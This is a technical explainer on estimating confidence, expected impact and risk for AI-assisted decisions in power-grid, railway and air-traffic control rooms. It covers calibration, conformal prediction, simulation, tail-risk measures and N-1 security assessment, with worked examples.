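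The network also treats the remaining errors of different aircraft as independent, which affects the estimated probability that one will land before another. Suppose it predicts that one aircraft will land 60 seconds before another, and the standard deviations of their errors are 60 and 80 seconds. If the errors are independent, the probability that the first aircraft lands ahead is 73%. If the same wind delays both aircraft and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 80%.

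Quantile regression avoids assuming any particular shape. A quantile is a value that the outcome stays below with a given probability, so a train's delay stays below its 95% quantile 95% of the time. To learn a quantile q at level τ, the model minimises the pinball loss:

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.95, each minute of delay above q adds 0.95 to the loss, and each minute below q adds 0.05. Raising q slightly therefore lowers the loss by 0.95 per minute for every case above q and raises it by 0.05 per minute for every case below. The two effects balance when 5% of cases lie above q. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) uses this loss to forecast flight delays and notes that the 5% and 95% quantiles together give a 90% interval.

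The same paper also describes a way to estimate the probability of a specific event, such as a delay of more than 20 minutes. The method trains one model for each delay threshold (0 minutes, 5 minutes and so on up to 60), then caps each probability at the one for the previous threshold, since a delay cannot be more likely to exceed 20 minutes than 15. An operator who cares about a particular limit can directly read the probability of exceeding it.

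Quantile regression is fast and accounts for randomness in the outcome, but it doesn't show when the model lacks data. Its quantiles can also be wrong on new cases. At Kelmarsh, one of the two wind farms in Somers's study, the 90% ranges from quantile regression contained the true output 88% of the time for forecasts made half an hour ahead, 85% for three hours ahead and 83% for a day ahead.

### Simulating many futures

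When delays spread from train to train, forecasting each train separately misses much of the problem. Another approach is to simulate the whole network many times with random variation and count how often each result occurs.

*Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (Elliker, Read and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulator, built from records of more than three million train movements on the Belgian network between 2022 and 2024. Every 30 seconds of simulated time, a neural network gives the probabilities that each train stays where it is, advances one station or advances two. The simulator draws each train's move at random from these probabilities and repeats the process for about half an hour of simulated traffic. It runs 50 of these simulations for each snapshot of the network, which takes about 1.5 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The 50 simulated delays for a train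 at a given station form the forecast distribution for that delay.

On 1.6 million arrivals from 2024, the median of the 50 delays was off by 52 seconds on average, compared with 61 seconds for a network of the same type that predicted delays directly. But the ranges were too narrow, with the 80% interval containing the true delay only about 70% of the time. Elliker and colleagues attribute this to extreme delays that the simulator rarely produces.

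Fifty runs are too few to estimate the probability of rare events. If an outcome has a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of the 50 runs contains it, and the system would then put its probability at zero. More runs would help with this, but they would not by themselves correct probabilities that the network has learned wrongly.

A simulator's forecasts for individual cases need testing, as well as how much its results vary overall. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated descents of the 737-800 with real ones that the model had not seen. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of descent time was 15.8 percentage points, and the average shift needed to turn one into the other was 31.8 seconds. This tests whether the simulated flights as a group vary like real ones. A simulator could pass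 by drawing every descent at random from past flights, but it would then give the same forecast for every aircraft of that type.

### Why an agent's scores are not probabilities of success

An agent's action probability and value score can both be far from its probability of success. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) defines the policy π(a|s) as the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training raises the probability of the action that earns the most reward, however small its lead. If one switching action clears an overload 52% of the time and another 50%, a fully trained agent may choose the better one every time, which gives it an action probability of 100%. If two actions both work 99% of the time, the agent may choose each half the time, which gives each an action probability of 50%.

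The value of an action, or Q-value, is the expected sum of future rewards if the agent takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the agent earns one point for every five-minute step that the grid survives, and γ is 1. The first action keeps the grid running for exactly 50 steps. The second has a 50% chance of keeping it running for 100 steps and a 50% chance of causing an immediate blackout. Both actions have a value of 50, but the grid is certain to survive the next hour under the first and has only a 50% chance under the second.

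A value equals a probability of success in the special case where the reward is 1 if the named event occurs and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Developers can train an additional value estimate with this reward. However, this estimate still assumes that the agent makes all later decisions, whereas an operator may accept one recommendation and reject the next.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of future reward instead of only its average. For example, the network can output a set of quantiles, which it learns with the pinball loss. In the example above, the distribution would show that the risky action earns either 0 or 100 points. This method needs only one network and captures the randomness represented in the simulator, but not the simulator's errors.

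An ensemble of value networks instead measures uncertainty that comes from gaps in the agent's training. Close estimates, such as 48, 50 and 52, suggest that the agent has met many similar situations, while widely spread ones, such as 10, 50 and 90, suggest that it has not. The system must run every network, and the estimates are still in units of reward. Neither method converts them into the probability of a specific outcome.

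A separate predictor is often the simpler choice. It takes the network's state and the recommended action, and returns the probability that the overload clears. Developers can test and correct the predictor without retraining the agent.

Recommending the action with the highest estimated success rate also inflates confidence. Suppose three actions each have a true success rate of 80%, and each estimate is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, so the estimates are right on average. If the errors are independent, the system's stated confidence in the action it recommends averages 87.5%, because all three estimates are 70% only one time in eight. Developers should therefore calibrate the predictor on the actions the system recommends, since a check on all candidate actions would miss this error.

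### Correcting probabilities after training

Recalibration learns a correction to the model's confidence estimates from cases with known outcomes, and leaves the model itself unchanged. These cases must be separate from the training data, because a model usually looks better on data it has already fitted.

Temperature scaling adjusts all probabilities with a single number T. Many classifiers first compute a raw score z and then convert it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a yes-or-no outcome. The procedure is:

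1. Collect the raw scores and the outcomes for the held-out cases.
2. For a trial value of T, replace each z with z/T and recompute the probabilities.
3. Calculate the average logarithmic score of these probabilities.
4. Repeat with other values and keep the T that gives the best score.
5. At run time, divide every new raw score by this T.

A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities toward 50%, and a temperature below 1 pushes them toward 0% and 100%. A single temperature cannot correct one part of the scale and leave another unchanged, as the earlier record of 300 recommendations shows. Of the actions with a stated confidence of 0.9, 80% succeeded, while the 0.6 group was already accurate. The best temperature for this record, about 1.56, correctly lowers 0.9 to 0.80 but also wrongly lowers 0.6 to 0.56.

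Isotonic regression is more flexible. It assumes only that the success rate should not fall as the stated probability rises:

1. Sort the held-out cases by stated probability, and group cases with the same value.
2. Calculate the success rate in each group.
3. Wherever a group has a lower rate than the group before it, merge the two and calculate their joint rate.
4. Repeat until the rates no longer fall anywhere.
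5. At run time, replace each stated probability with the rate of its group.

If equal-sized groups with stated probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 succeed 40%, 62%, 58% and 75% of the time, the method merges the middle two at 60%. The record of 300 recommendations needs no merging, so the method changes 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. The method's flexibility is a weakness when data are scarce. If the ten cases with the highest stated probabilities all happened to succeed, it would raise the confidence for similar cases to 100%.

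Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both add almost no delay when the system is running. Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, while isotonic regression can give options with close scores the same score. Neither method adds information about the case, and either may fit later cases poorly.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds ranges that contain the true value a guaranteed share of the time, without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. It works with any predictor, even a poor one. The original version searches through possible outcomes for every new case, which takes a lot of computation. The split version divides the data once and avoids retraining, as *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach* (2025) explains in a study of data-centre scheduling.

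Suppose a model forecasts line loading, and the developer wants ranges that miss the true value at most 10% of the time:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Set aside 99 other cases for calibration, and for each one calculate a score, such as the absolute difference between the forecast and the true loading.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate k = (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounding up if the result is not a whole number. The bound is the 90th smallest score.
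5. For a new case, state the forecast plus and minus this bound.

If the 90th smallest score is 6 percentage points and the new forecast is 88% of the limit, the stated range is 82% to 94%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same ranking rule to set alerts with a chosen miss rate.

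Under the rule, an error target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, k is larger than the number of cases, and only an infinite range keeps the guarantee.

The guarantee is an average over cases and does not apply specifically to the case on the screen, so coverage in storms can still be far below 90%. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the cases are independent draws from the same conditions, the long-run coverage from a single set of 99 calibration cases varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

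Operators often need to know about a whole period, such as whether a line will stay below its limit for the next two hours. A forecast in five-minute steps has 24 chances to be wrong in that period, so 90% coverage at each step does not give 90% coverage overall. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) mentions a simple remedy, the union bound, which divides the allowed error among the steps. For 90% coverage over 24 steps, each step could be wrong only 0.42% of the time, which requires at least 239 calibration cases and produces wide ranges. The paper gets tighter ranges by giving each whole trajectory a single score and calibrating on those scores.

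The calibration errors can also be used to estimate the probability of a specific event, such as an overload. Suppose the system forecasts that loading will fall to 92% of the limit after a switching action. If the true loading was at least 8 points above the forecast in 4 of the 99 calibration cases, a cautious estimate of the chance of an overload is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 5%. The system could then state 95% confidence that loading will stay below the limit. Developers still need to check against outcomes whether actions with a stated confidence of 95% succeed 95% of the time, because the coverage guarantee does not ensure this.

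Somers's wind farm study shows how well the method works outside textbook conditions. The two farms, Kelmarsh in England and Penmanshiel in Scotland, have 20 turbines between them. Somers took the 90% ranges from six forecasting models, half an hour, three hours and a day ahead, and corrected them with conformalised quantile regression. If a model's range runs from l to u and the true output is y, the score is

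s = max(l − y, y − u)

The score is positive when the true value falls outside the range and negative when it falls inside. The method selects a bound Q from up to 1,000 recent scores and changes the range to run from l − Q to u + Q. If the original ranges were too wide, Q is negative and they shrink.

At Kelmarsh, this correction raised the day-ahead coverage of quantile regression from 83% to 90%, while the average width of its ranges grew from 38% to 41% of the farm's capacity. It also narrowed the overly wide ranges of a standard time-series model from 90% of capacity to 81%. Coverage came close to 90% even though the guarantee did not strictly apply, since wind output is not exchangeable (one half-hour resembles the next, and the seasons differ).

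Coverage was again poor in strong winds, which the averages did not show. Somers therefore calibrated separately for light, moderate and strong forecast winds. When the forecast was for strong wind, every model then had between 87% and 92% coverage. The ranges also became 2–4% narrower overall. But in 16% of the periods with strong wind, the weather forecast had predicted moderate wind. Coverage in these periods was about 55% with or without either correction. Calibrating by group could not help because the system had put these periods in the wrong group. Other conformal methods adjust the ranges as errors occur, but they can react only after the forecast has turned out to be wrong.

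### Confidence from language models

A language model can also recommend actions or explain them in a control room, and an operator can ask it how sure it is. The model's answer is generated text, like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

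Developers can also estimate a language model's confidence without asking it, by using the probabilities it calculates as it writes. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If it must answer "yes" or "no" to whether an action will clear the overload, developers can read the probability of "yes". For longer answers, the token probabilities depend on the wording as well as the content. For example, "open the breaker" and "the breaker should be opened" make the same recommendation, but its probability is split between the two wordings. Reading the probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but developers need access to the model's internal output.

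Developers can also ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 18 of 20 answers recommend the same switching action, the agreement is 90%, even if the wording differs. Generating 20 answers takes 20 times the computation of generating one. The method also measures only consistency, so an error about the grid that affects every answer produces high agreement on a bad action.

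*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A measure based on token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. The paper also reports earlier work in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. Both findings can be true because a score can rank answers well and still be far from the true success rate.

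*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses and states its chance of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and those that spent more effort on reasoning generally did better, but newer models did not always improve on older ones. A supplier's upgrade could therefore make recommendations more accurate but their stated confidence less reliable, so developers would have to retest calibration after each model change.

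Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard questions, and underconfident on easy ones. This is a problem in a control room because operators most need to be warned that a recommendation may be wrong when the situation is difficult. Temperature scaling would not remove this pattern, because if an easy case and a hard case both have 80% confidence, any correction based on that number alone changes them equally.

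A model's stated probabilities can carry some useful information even when the problems are difficult. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The area under the ROC curve was 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure measures how well the probabilities rank the problems, not how well calibrated they are, because halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

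None of these tests involved a power grid, a railway or air traffic. Until such tests exist, it is safer for the language model to explain the recommendation and for the confidence percentage to come from a predictor or simulator whose past predictions can be checked against outcomes. If developers use the language model's own number, they can recalibrate it on past cases from the same control room.

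### The methods compared

| Method | What it computes | Uncertainty it captures | Cost at run time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | A normal distribution based on similar past cases | Gaps in the data, plus chance through a noise term | Low to moderate; training is expensive with many cases | Only if the model's assumptions hold |
| Deep ensemble | The average and spread of several networks | Chance, and gaps on which the networks disagree | One run per network | None |
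| Predicted mean and spread | A normal distribution from one network | Chance | One run | None |
| Quantile regression | Values that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities | Chance | One run per model | None on new cases |
| Simulated futures | The share of runs in which an event occurs | Chance, as the simulator represents it | Many simulations | None about the real network |
| Distributional value estimate | The distribution of future reward | Chance, as the simulator represents it | One run | None about a named outcome |
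| Ensemble of value estimates | Several estimates of average future reward | Gaps in the agent's training | One run per network | None about a named outcome |
| Temperature scaling or isotonic regression | A correction to stated probabilities | Nothing new | Almost none | None on new cases |
| Split conformal prediction | A range based on past errors | Total error, without separating its causes | Almost none beyond the forecast | Average coverage, if cases are exchangeable |
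| Language model's stated confidence | A number in generated text | Unclear | A short extra answer | None |
| Token probabilities | The probability of the generated words | Uncertainty about the wording and the answer together | Almost none | None |
| Agreement between answers | The share of answers that match | Inconsistency, but not shared errors | One run per answer | None |

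## How are expected impact and risk calculated for each option?

A calibrated probability that an action will clear an overload meets only the confidence part of the requirement. To state expected impact and risk, the system must also estimate how each option would affect the operator's KPIs in the situations that could arise. A general method is to simulate many possible futures and summarise the results.

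### From a forecast to the figures on the screen

The calculation has four steps:

1. Generate scenarios. A scenario is one possible course of the next few hours, with specific values for demand, weather and faults.
2. Simulate every option in every scenario, including the option of doing nothing.
3. Record each KPI in each simulation.
4. Summarise the recorded values for each option.

The scenarios need to combine events as realistically as possible. For example, a storm raises wind generation and makes line faults more likely. If the system draws wind and faults independently, too few scenarios combine high wind with line faults, and the estimated risk is too low. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) avoids separate draws by building a database of likely grid conditions from weather data, a market model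 and a model of operators' preventive actions. It then draws whole grid conditions from this database and simulates faults in each.

Every option should be tested on the same scenarios. Otherwise, one may look better only because its scenarios had calmer weather. The expected impact of an option is then its average difference from doing nothing across those scenarios.

The system can calculate the other figures from the same simulations:

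- **90% interval:** the range that remains after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the values.
- **Probability of breaching a limit:** the share of scenarios in which the KPI crosses the limit at any time.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** the average loss over a fixed worst share of the scenarios, such as the worst 5%.

The probability of a breach has to be calculated from whole scenarios, because it can't be worked out from each line's separate probability of overloading. Suppose two lines each overload in 2% of scenarios. The chance that at least one overloads is 2% if they always overload together and 4% if they never do.

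Ordinary random sampling produces few examples of rare faults. If a double fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance, 1,000 scenarios will contain about one example. Importance sampling simulates the fault more often than it really occurs, then corrects for the difference so that the estimate is still right on average. The system might include the fault in 10% of the scenarios, which gives about 100 examples, and give each of those a weight of 0.01, the true probability divided by the sampling probability. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) uses a similar method to estimate the probability of rare overloads on a model of the Israeli grid with 36 lines and 11 generators. Sabot and colleagues combine ordinary and deliberately biased samples, and provide statistical indicators for how many of each to simulate.

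### The running example worked through

In the running example, an overload that persists costs 1,000,000 euros. The expected cost of an option is the cost of the action plus the probability of failure times this loss:

- A (switch a substation): 0 + 0.03 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 euros
- B (reschedule generation): 40,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 euros
- C (wait): 0 + 0.40 × 1,000,000 = 400,000 euros

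Option A looks best. The order changes if the operator looks at the worst 5% of outcomes. For A, these consist of the 3% of cases in which it fails and another 2% in which it succeeds at no cost. For B, they consist of the 1% in which it fails, at a total cost of 1,040,000 euros, and another 4% in which it succeeds and costs 40,000. The average losses are:

- A: (0.03 × 1,000,000 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.05 = 600,000 euros
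- B: (0.01 × 1,040,000 + 0.04 × 40,000) / 0.05 = 240,000 euros

Option C fails in all of its worst 5%, so its figure is 1,000,000 euros.

| Option | Expected cost | 90% interval | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 0 to 0 | 600,000 |
| B | 50,000 | 40,000 to 40,000 | 240,000 |
| C | 400,000 | 0 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 90% interval for A is misleading. A causes no loss in 97% of cases, so the interval leaves out the failures and makes the option look free of risk. Intervals suit KPIs that vary smoothly, such as delay minutes. For all-or-nothing outcomes, the operator needs the probability of failure and the size of the loss it would cause.

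The comparison also depends on the choice of 5%. B has the lower tail loss when the tail is defined as anything from just over the worst 1% of outcomes to the worst 50%. In the worst 1%, both options always fail, and A is 40,000 euros cheaper because the operator has not paid for rescheduling. The share should therefore be fixed in advance, so that no one could pick the one that favours the option they already prefer.

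All of these figures depend on the stated probabilities, and A has the lower expected cost only if its failure probability is below the 5% break-even point calculated earlier. If A really fails 10% of the time, its expected cost is 100,000 euros and its average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 1,000,000 euros. An operator who chose A because of the stated 3% would then lose 50,000 euros more on average than with B.

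Running more simulations would not reveal this mistake. Going from 1,000 scenarios to a million cuts the standard error of a 3% failure rate from about 0.5 percentage points to about 0.02, but the estimate stays wrong if the scenarios are too mild.

### What learned simulators add in speed and in error

The number of simulations grows quickly because each option has to be checked against every line failure in every scenario. A load flow calculates the power on every line, and an N-1 check needs at least one load flow for each line that could fail. The French grid has about 10,000 lines, according to *Optimization of computational budget for power system risk assessment* (2018). At one load flow per line, checking three options in 1,000 scenarios would take about 30 million load flows.

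A learned simulator is a neural network trained to reproduce the results of a slower physical calculation. For power grids, this is often a graph neural network, which represents the grid as points joined by lines and passes information between neighbouring points. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) tests such networks on a standard grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. A conventional solver takes more than 1.4 seconds to evaluate 100 outages, while the networks take at most 1 millisecond. At these speeds, 30 million load flows would take nearly five days with the conventional solver and at most five minutes with a network. The French grid is much larger than the test grid, so both would be slower on it, although a control room could run many calculations in parallel.

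A neural network can return physically impossible flows, for example with more power leaving a bus than entering it. On the 118-bus grid, the raw predictions were mixed in accuracy and physical consistency, and a hybrid that combines the network with a further calculation was the most consistent. LF Energy's slides about AINETUS describe another approach, a graph neural solver that learns by reducing violations of the conservation law at each point in the grid, so developers do not need to supply solved examples.

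Even a physically consistent prediction can be inaccurate, and small errors matter most near a limit. Suppose a learned simulator predicts a loading of 98%, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The chance that the true loading exceeds 100% is about 25%, but a system that treats the prediction as exact would count it as safe. Developers can add the simulator's measured error to each result, or rerun cases near the limit with the full solver. They also need to measure the error in difficult conditions. *PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for power-flow solvers, includes single and double outages and cases close to the point where the power-flow equations have no solution.

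In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) show how these errors can affect decisions. They trained a graph neural network to predict the highest line loading one step (five minutes) after each possible action. On a 36-substation grid, the network narrowed 66,978 actions to at most 512, and a reinforcement learning agent chose one of them. The agent earned 94.6% of the reward earned by a program that simulated every candidate action, and took 0.9 milliseconds per step instead of 184.

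The results were weaker on a harder 118-bus test with deliberate attacks on lines. The agent kept the grid running for about 36 hours on average, compared with 60 hours for a specialised competitor. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap to their agent's limit of one action per step, and they also want to improve the network's predictions on large grids. They used only five test weeks for each grid. Their network predicts a single loading value, which they call risk, so a control room would still need a way to turn it into a probability of overload.

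A safer arrangement is to find promising options with fast calculations and check them with a full simulator. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes such a system at the Dutch grid company TenneT, although its fast stage uses simplified physics instead of a neural network. The tool screens all the relevant switching options with the simplified equations, then recalculates the best 20 to 30 daily plans with the same software that operators use, so operators see figures from the trusted simulator. However, the full check cannot recover a good option that the fast stage discarded.

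### Delay propagation on railways

On a railway, the impact of an action depends on how delay spreads between trains. *Systemic risk approach to mitigate delay cascading in railway networks* (2023) models several ways this happens. A late train can hold up another running close to it on the same line, and a service cannot depart until the vehicles it needs have arrived from an earlier service.

Traditional railway simulators use hand-written operating rules, and Elliker and colleagues report that these simulators' forecasts often fail to match real delays on busy networks. Their own Belgian simulator does not use such rules, but each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one, so small errors can accumulate until the simulated network no longer resembles anything in the training data.

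To reduce this problem, the neural network was trained in simulations it ran itself, where it learned to move each train back toward its recorded position. Its average error was 52 seconds, compared with 56 seconds when the same network was trained only on recorded situations. The error is still larger for predictions further ahead, rising from 22 seconds for arrivals in the next five minutes to 83 seconds for those 25 to 30 minutes away.

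A dispatcher deciding whether to hold a train could use such a simulator to run 50 simulations with the hold and 50 without it, then compare the total delay. The average might be informative, but estimates of the tail would be much less reliable. The worst 5% of 50 runs is only two or three, and this simulator rarely produces extreme delays, so it would probably underestimate CVaR.

Predicting normal traffic is also different from predicting what happens when a dispatcher intervenes. The Belgian records cover trains that dispatchers were already managing. If dispatchers mostly held trains on quiet evenings, a simulator could learn that holding causes little further delay and wrongly predict the same for a busy evening, unless its inputs showed how busy the evening was. Elliker and colleagues tested how well they could predict delays, but not how well they could predict the effects of alternative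 actions. A railway that wants to display expected impact should test those predictions separately.

### Conflict probability in air traffic

In air traffic control, a conflict occurs when two aircraft come closer than the required minimum, for example 5 nautical miles horizontally when they fly at the same altitude. It doesn't mean a collision. Paielli and Erzberger (1996), in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, developed a formula at NASA for estimating its probability. If the aircraft fly at constant velocity and the prediction errors are normally distributed, the horizontal probability can be written as

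P(conflict) = Φ((5 − d)/σ) − Φ((−5 − d)/σ)

Here d is the predicted closest distance in nautical miles, σ is the standard deviation of the error in that distance, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Most of the error is along the direction of flight, because pilots usually hold a constant airspeed and the wind changes their speed over the ground. This error typically grows by 0.25 nautical miles per minute in cruise, according to Paielli and Erzberger. The sideways error stays roughly constant, between about half a mile and a little over one mile.

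Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same speed on paths that cross at right angles, and their predicted closest distance is 8 miles. Each has a sideways error of 1 mile, and the errors are independent. Twenty minutes before the closest approach, σ is 5.1 miles and the probability of conflict is 27%. Five minutes before, σ is 1.6 miles and the probability is 3% if the predicted distance is still 8 miles. A controller who waits will therefore often find that no action is needed, but when it is, a late manoeuvre is usually less efficient and more abrupt.

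Simulation can replace the formula when the formula's assumptions do not hold. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) draws many possible positions and velocities and calculates the share that meet the conflict condition. Learned simulators can generate whole flight paths. *FlowATC* (2026) produces 20 possible paths for an aircraft and smooths their end points into a map of where the aircraft is likely to be. A simple count of conflicts over 20 paths could not show any probability between zero and 5%, which is too coarse for rare conflicts.

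*Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (De la Mota, Cerezo-Magaña and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the method of calculation. The researchers simulated flights near the Canary Islands using 300 wind forecasts for 19 March 2022. One pair of aircraft came within 5 miles in 2 of the 300 simulations, which gives a probability of 0.67%. Estimating a smooth distribution of the distance between the aircraft instead gave a probability of 2.6%. A third method, which checks whether a band of two standard deviations around the average distance reaches 5 miles, found no conflict.

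The researchers regard anything above 1% as a high risk, so only one of the first two methods rates this risk as high. They argue that simple counting underestimates the probability because it ignores how close the other simulations came to a conflict. This is plausible, but the study has no true probability to check the estimates against. Two conflicts in 300 independent simulations would be consistent with a true probability between about 0.1% and 2.4%. The researchers also gave equal weight to forecasts issued between 6 and 66 hours earlier, and the older ones may have made the wind look more uncertain than it was.

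New information can also change the probability quickly. If the two aircraft are within 25 miles of each other about two minutes before their closest approach, the estimate rises from 2.6% to 5.0%. The calculation took five and a half minutes on a laptop. A coarser version took two minutes but gave 1.5% instead of 2.6%, so the controller may have to accept a less accurate figure for urgent decisions.

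### Several KPIs at once

The running example measures everything in euros, but most control rooms have to balance KPIs in different units. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × KPI₁ + w₂ × KPI₂ + …

If lower scores are better, the weights determine how much of one impact offsets another. If a minute of delay has a weight of 1 and a switching operation has a weight of 5, an option can add up to five minutes of delay to avoid one switching operation without scoring worse.

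Expected cost and tail loss can be combined in the same way. Let λ be the weight on the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, and 1 − λ the weight on expected cost. In the running example, A scores 30,000 + 570,000λ and B scores 50,000 + 190,000λ. B has the lower, and therefore better, score when λ is above about 5%, so a slight concern about bad outcomes is enough to change the choice from A to B. C is worse than both at any weight.

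A and B form the trade-off set, also called the Pareto front. This is the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every KPI and better on one. Showing the set avoids committing to a single weight, and it can include compromises that a weighted sum would miss. Suppose three railway plans cause these delays:

| Plan | Passenger delay (minutes) | Freight delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
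| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |

No plan is better than plan 2 on both measures. But if the weights add up to 1, plan 2 always scores 6, while the better of the other two plans scores at most 5, and lower scores are better. A system that shows only the plan with the best weighted sum will therefore not show plan 2 under any weights.

GridOptions has five objectives. Two concern line loading, one with the whole grid available and the other after an outage. The other three are to switch at fewer times of the day, change less at each switch, and keep the grid's layout simple. The tool draws many random sets of weights for these objectives and keeps several of the best plans for each set, so that compromises like plan 2 can be kept too. The operator then chooses from the resulting plans. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested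 lines by 10–20%.

Some limits should not be traded off against other goals. In a weighted sum, a large enough cost saving could outweigh an overloaded line. GridOptions therefore uses fast calculations to remove configurations that exceed the security limits before it compares the rest. When the future is uncertain, few options have zero chance of breaching a limit, so the rule needs a maximum acceptable probability, such as 1%.

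Someone has to choose these weights and probabilities. The developers of a reinforcement learning agent make part of this choice when they design its reward. The choice also affects other people. In air traffic, for example, Mussi and colleagues list airlines, airports and national air forces among those involved, although a single supervisor or controller typically makes the final decision. It seems best for the infrastructure company and its regulator to set the firm limits and the value of serious harm in advance. The operator can then use local knowledge to choose among the acceptable options, without having to decide during a shift how heavily to weigh a blackout.

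### N-1 and probabilistic security assessment

The N-1 rule is a firm limit of this kind. It is deterministic, meaning the grid must survive every outage on a fixed list, however unlikely. Probabilistic security assessment instead accounts for how likely the grid is to become unstable and what the consequences would be. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) states that the deterministic approach has provided a high level of security in the past, but that a probabilistic one can direct resources to the highest-risk scenarios.

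*Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?* (Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel, 2016) compares the two on an invented grid with three nodes, three lines and three generators. Customers need 100 megawatts for one hour. The cheapest generation plan that satisfies N-1 costs 2,325 euros. This plan relies on the operator rescheduling generation after an outage, and the N-1 calculation assumes that this always works.

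The researchers then assume that rescheduling fails 20% of the time. If one particular line goes out and rescheduling fails, the other two lines overload and disconnect, and customers lose 87.5 of their 100 megawatts. This costs 34,250 euros, or 82% of the largest loss possible in the example, and has a probability of about 2 in 100,000 in the hour. Across all outages, failed rescheduling adds 14.70 euros to the expected cost. The plan satisfies N-1, but an operator could not tell from the N-1 result that such a large loss is possible.

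Researchers have proposed probabilistic alternatives since the 1970s, but Karangelos and colleagues wrote in 2016 that grid companies and regulators had not accepted any of them. They blame poor data, heavy computation, the difficulty of measuring social benefits, and disagreement over who should pay. A second example, with two neighbouring control areas, shows why it is hard to agree on who pays. When a line in one area fails and rescheduling does not work, the total loss can reach 19,750 euros, of which 6,000 falls on customers in the other area, so an operator who counts only local losses would miss nearly a third of the total.

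Control-room software still normally shows ranked lists of limit violations or security margins, according to *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026). That paper's method calculates probabilities but uses them only internally, to sort outages into risk categories. N-1 does not need an estimate of how often each line fails, so an error in such an estimate cannot make an insecure plan pass. For AI recommendations, it is sensible to require every option to pass N-1 and then use probabilities to compare those that do.

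### Does probability times severity hide rare disasters?

A common objection to expected cost is that it can make a disaster look minor. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a blackout that costs a billion euros adds 10,000 euros to an option's expected cost, the same as a certain payment of that amount. A company can easily absorb the payment, but a blackout may endanger lives, and later savings can't undo that harm.

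CVaR gives the blackout more weight but can still obscure it. If all the other outcomes cost nothing, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 200,000 euros, because the billion-euro loss is averaged with thousands of harmless cases. Averaging over a smaller share of the worst cases would make the blackout more visible, but would also require many more scenarios to estimate.

Karangelos and colleagues answer the objection by limiting the chance of a disaster first and minimising expected cost second. If s is the loss from an interruption, the first condition is

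P(s ≤ s_max) ≥ 1 − ε

where s_max is the largest acceptable loss and ε is the permitted probability of exceeding it. In the three-node example, they set s_max to 14,000 euros and ε to zero. The cheapest plan that meets this condition costs 2,650 euros, which is 325 euros more than the N-1 plan, and reduces the worst loss from 34,250 to 13,500 euros.

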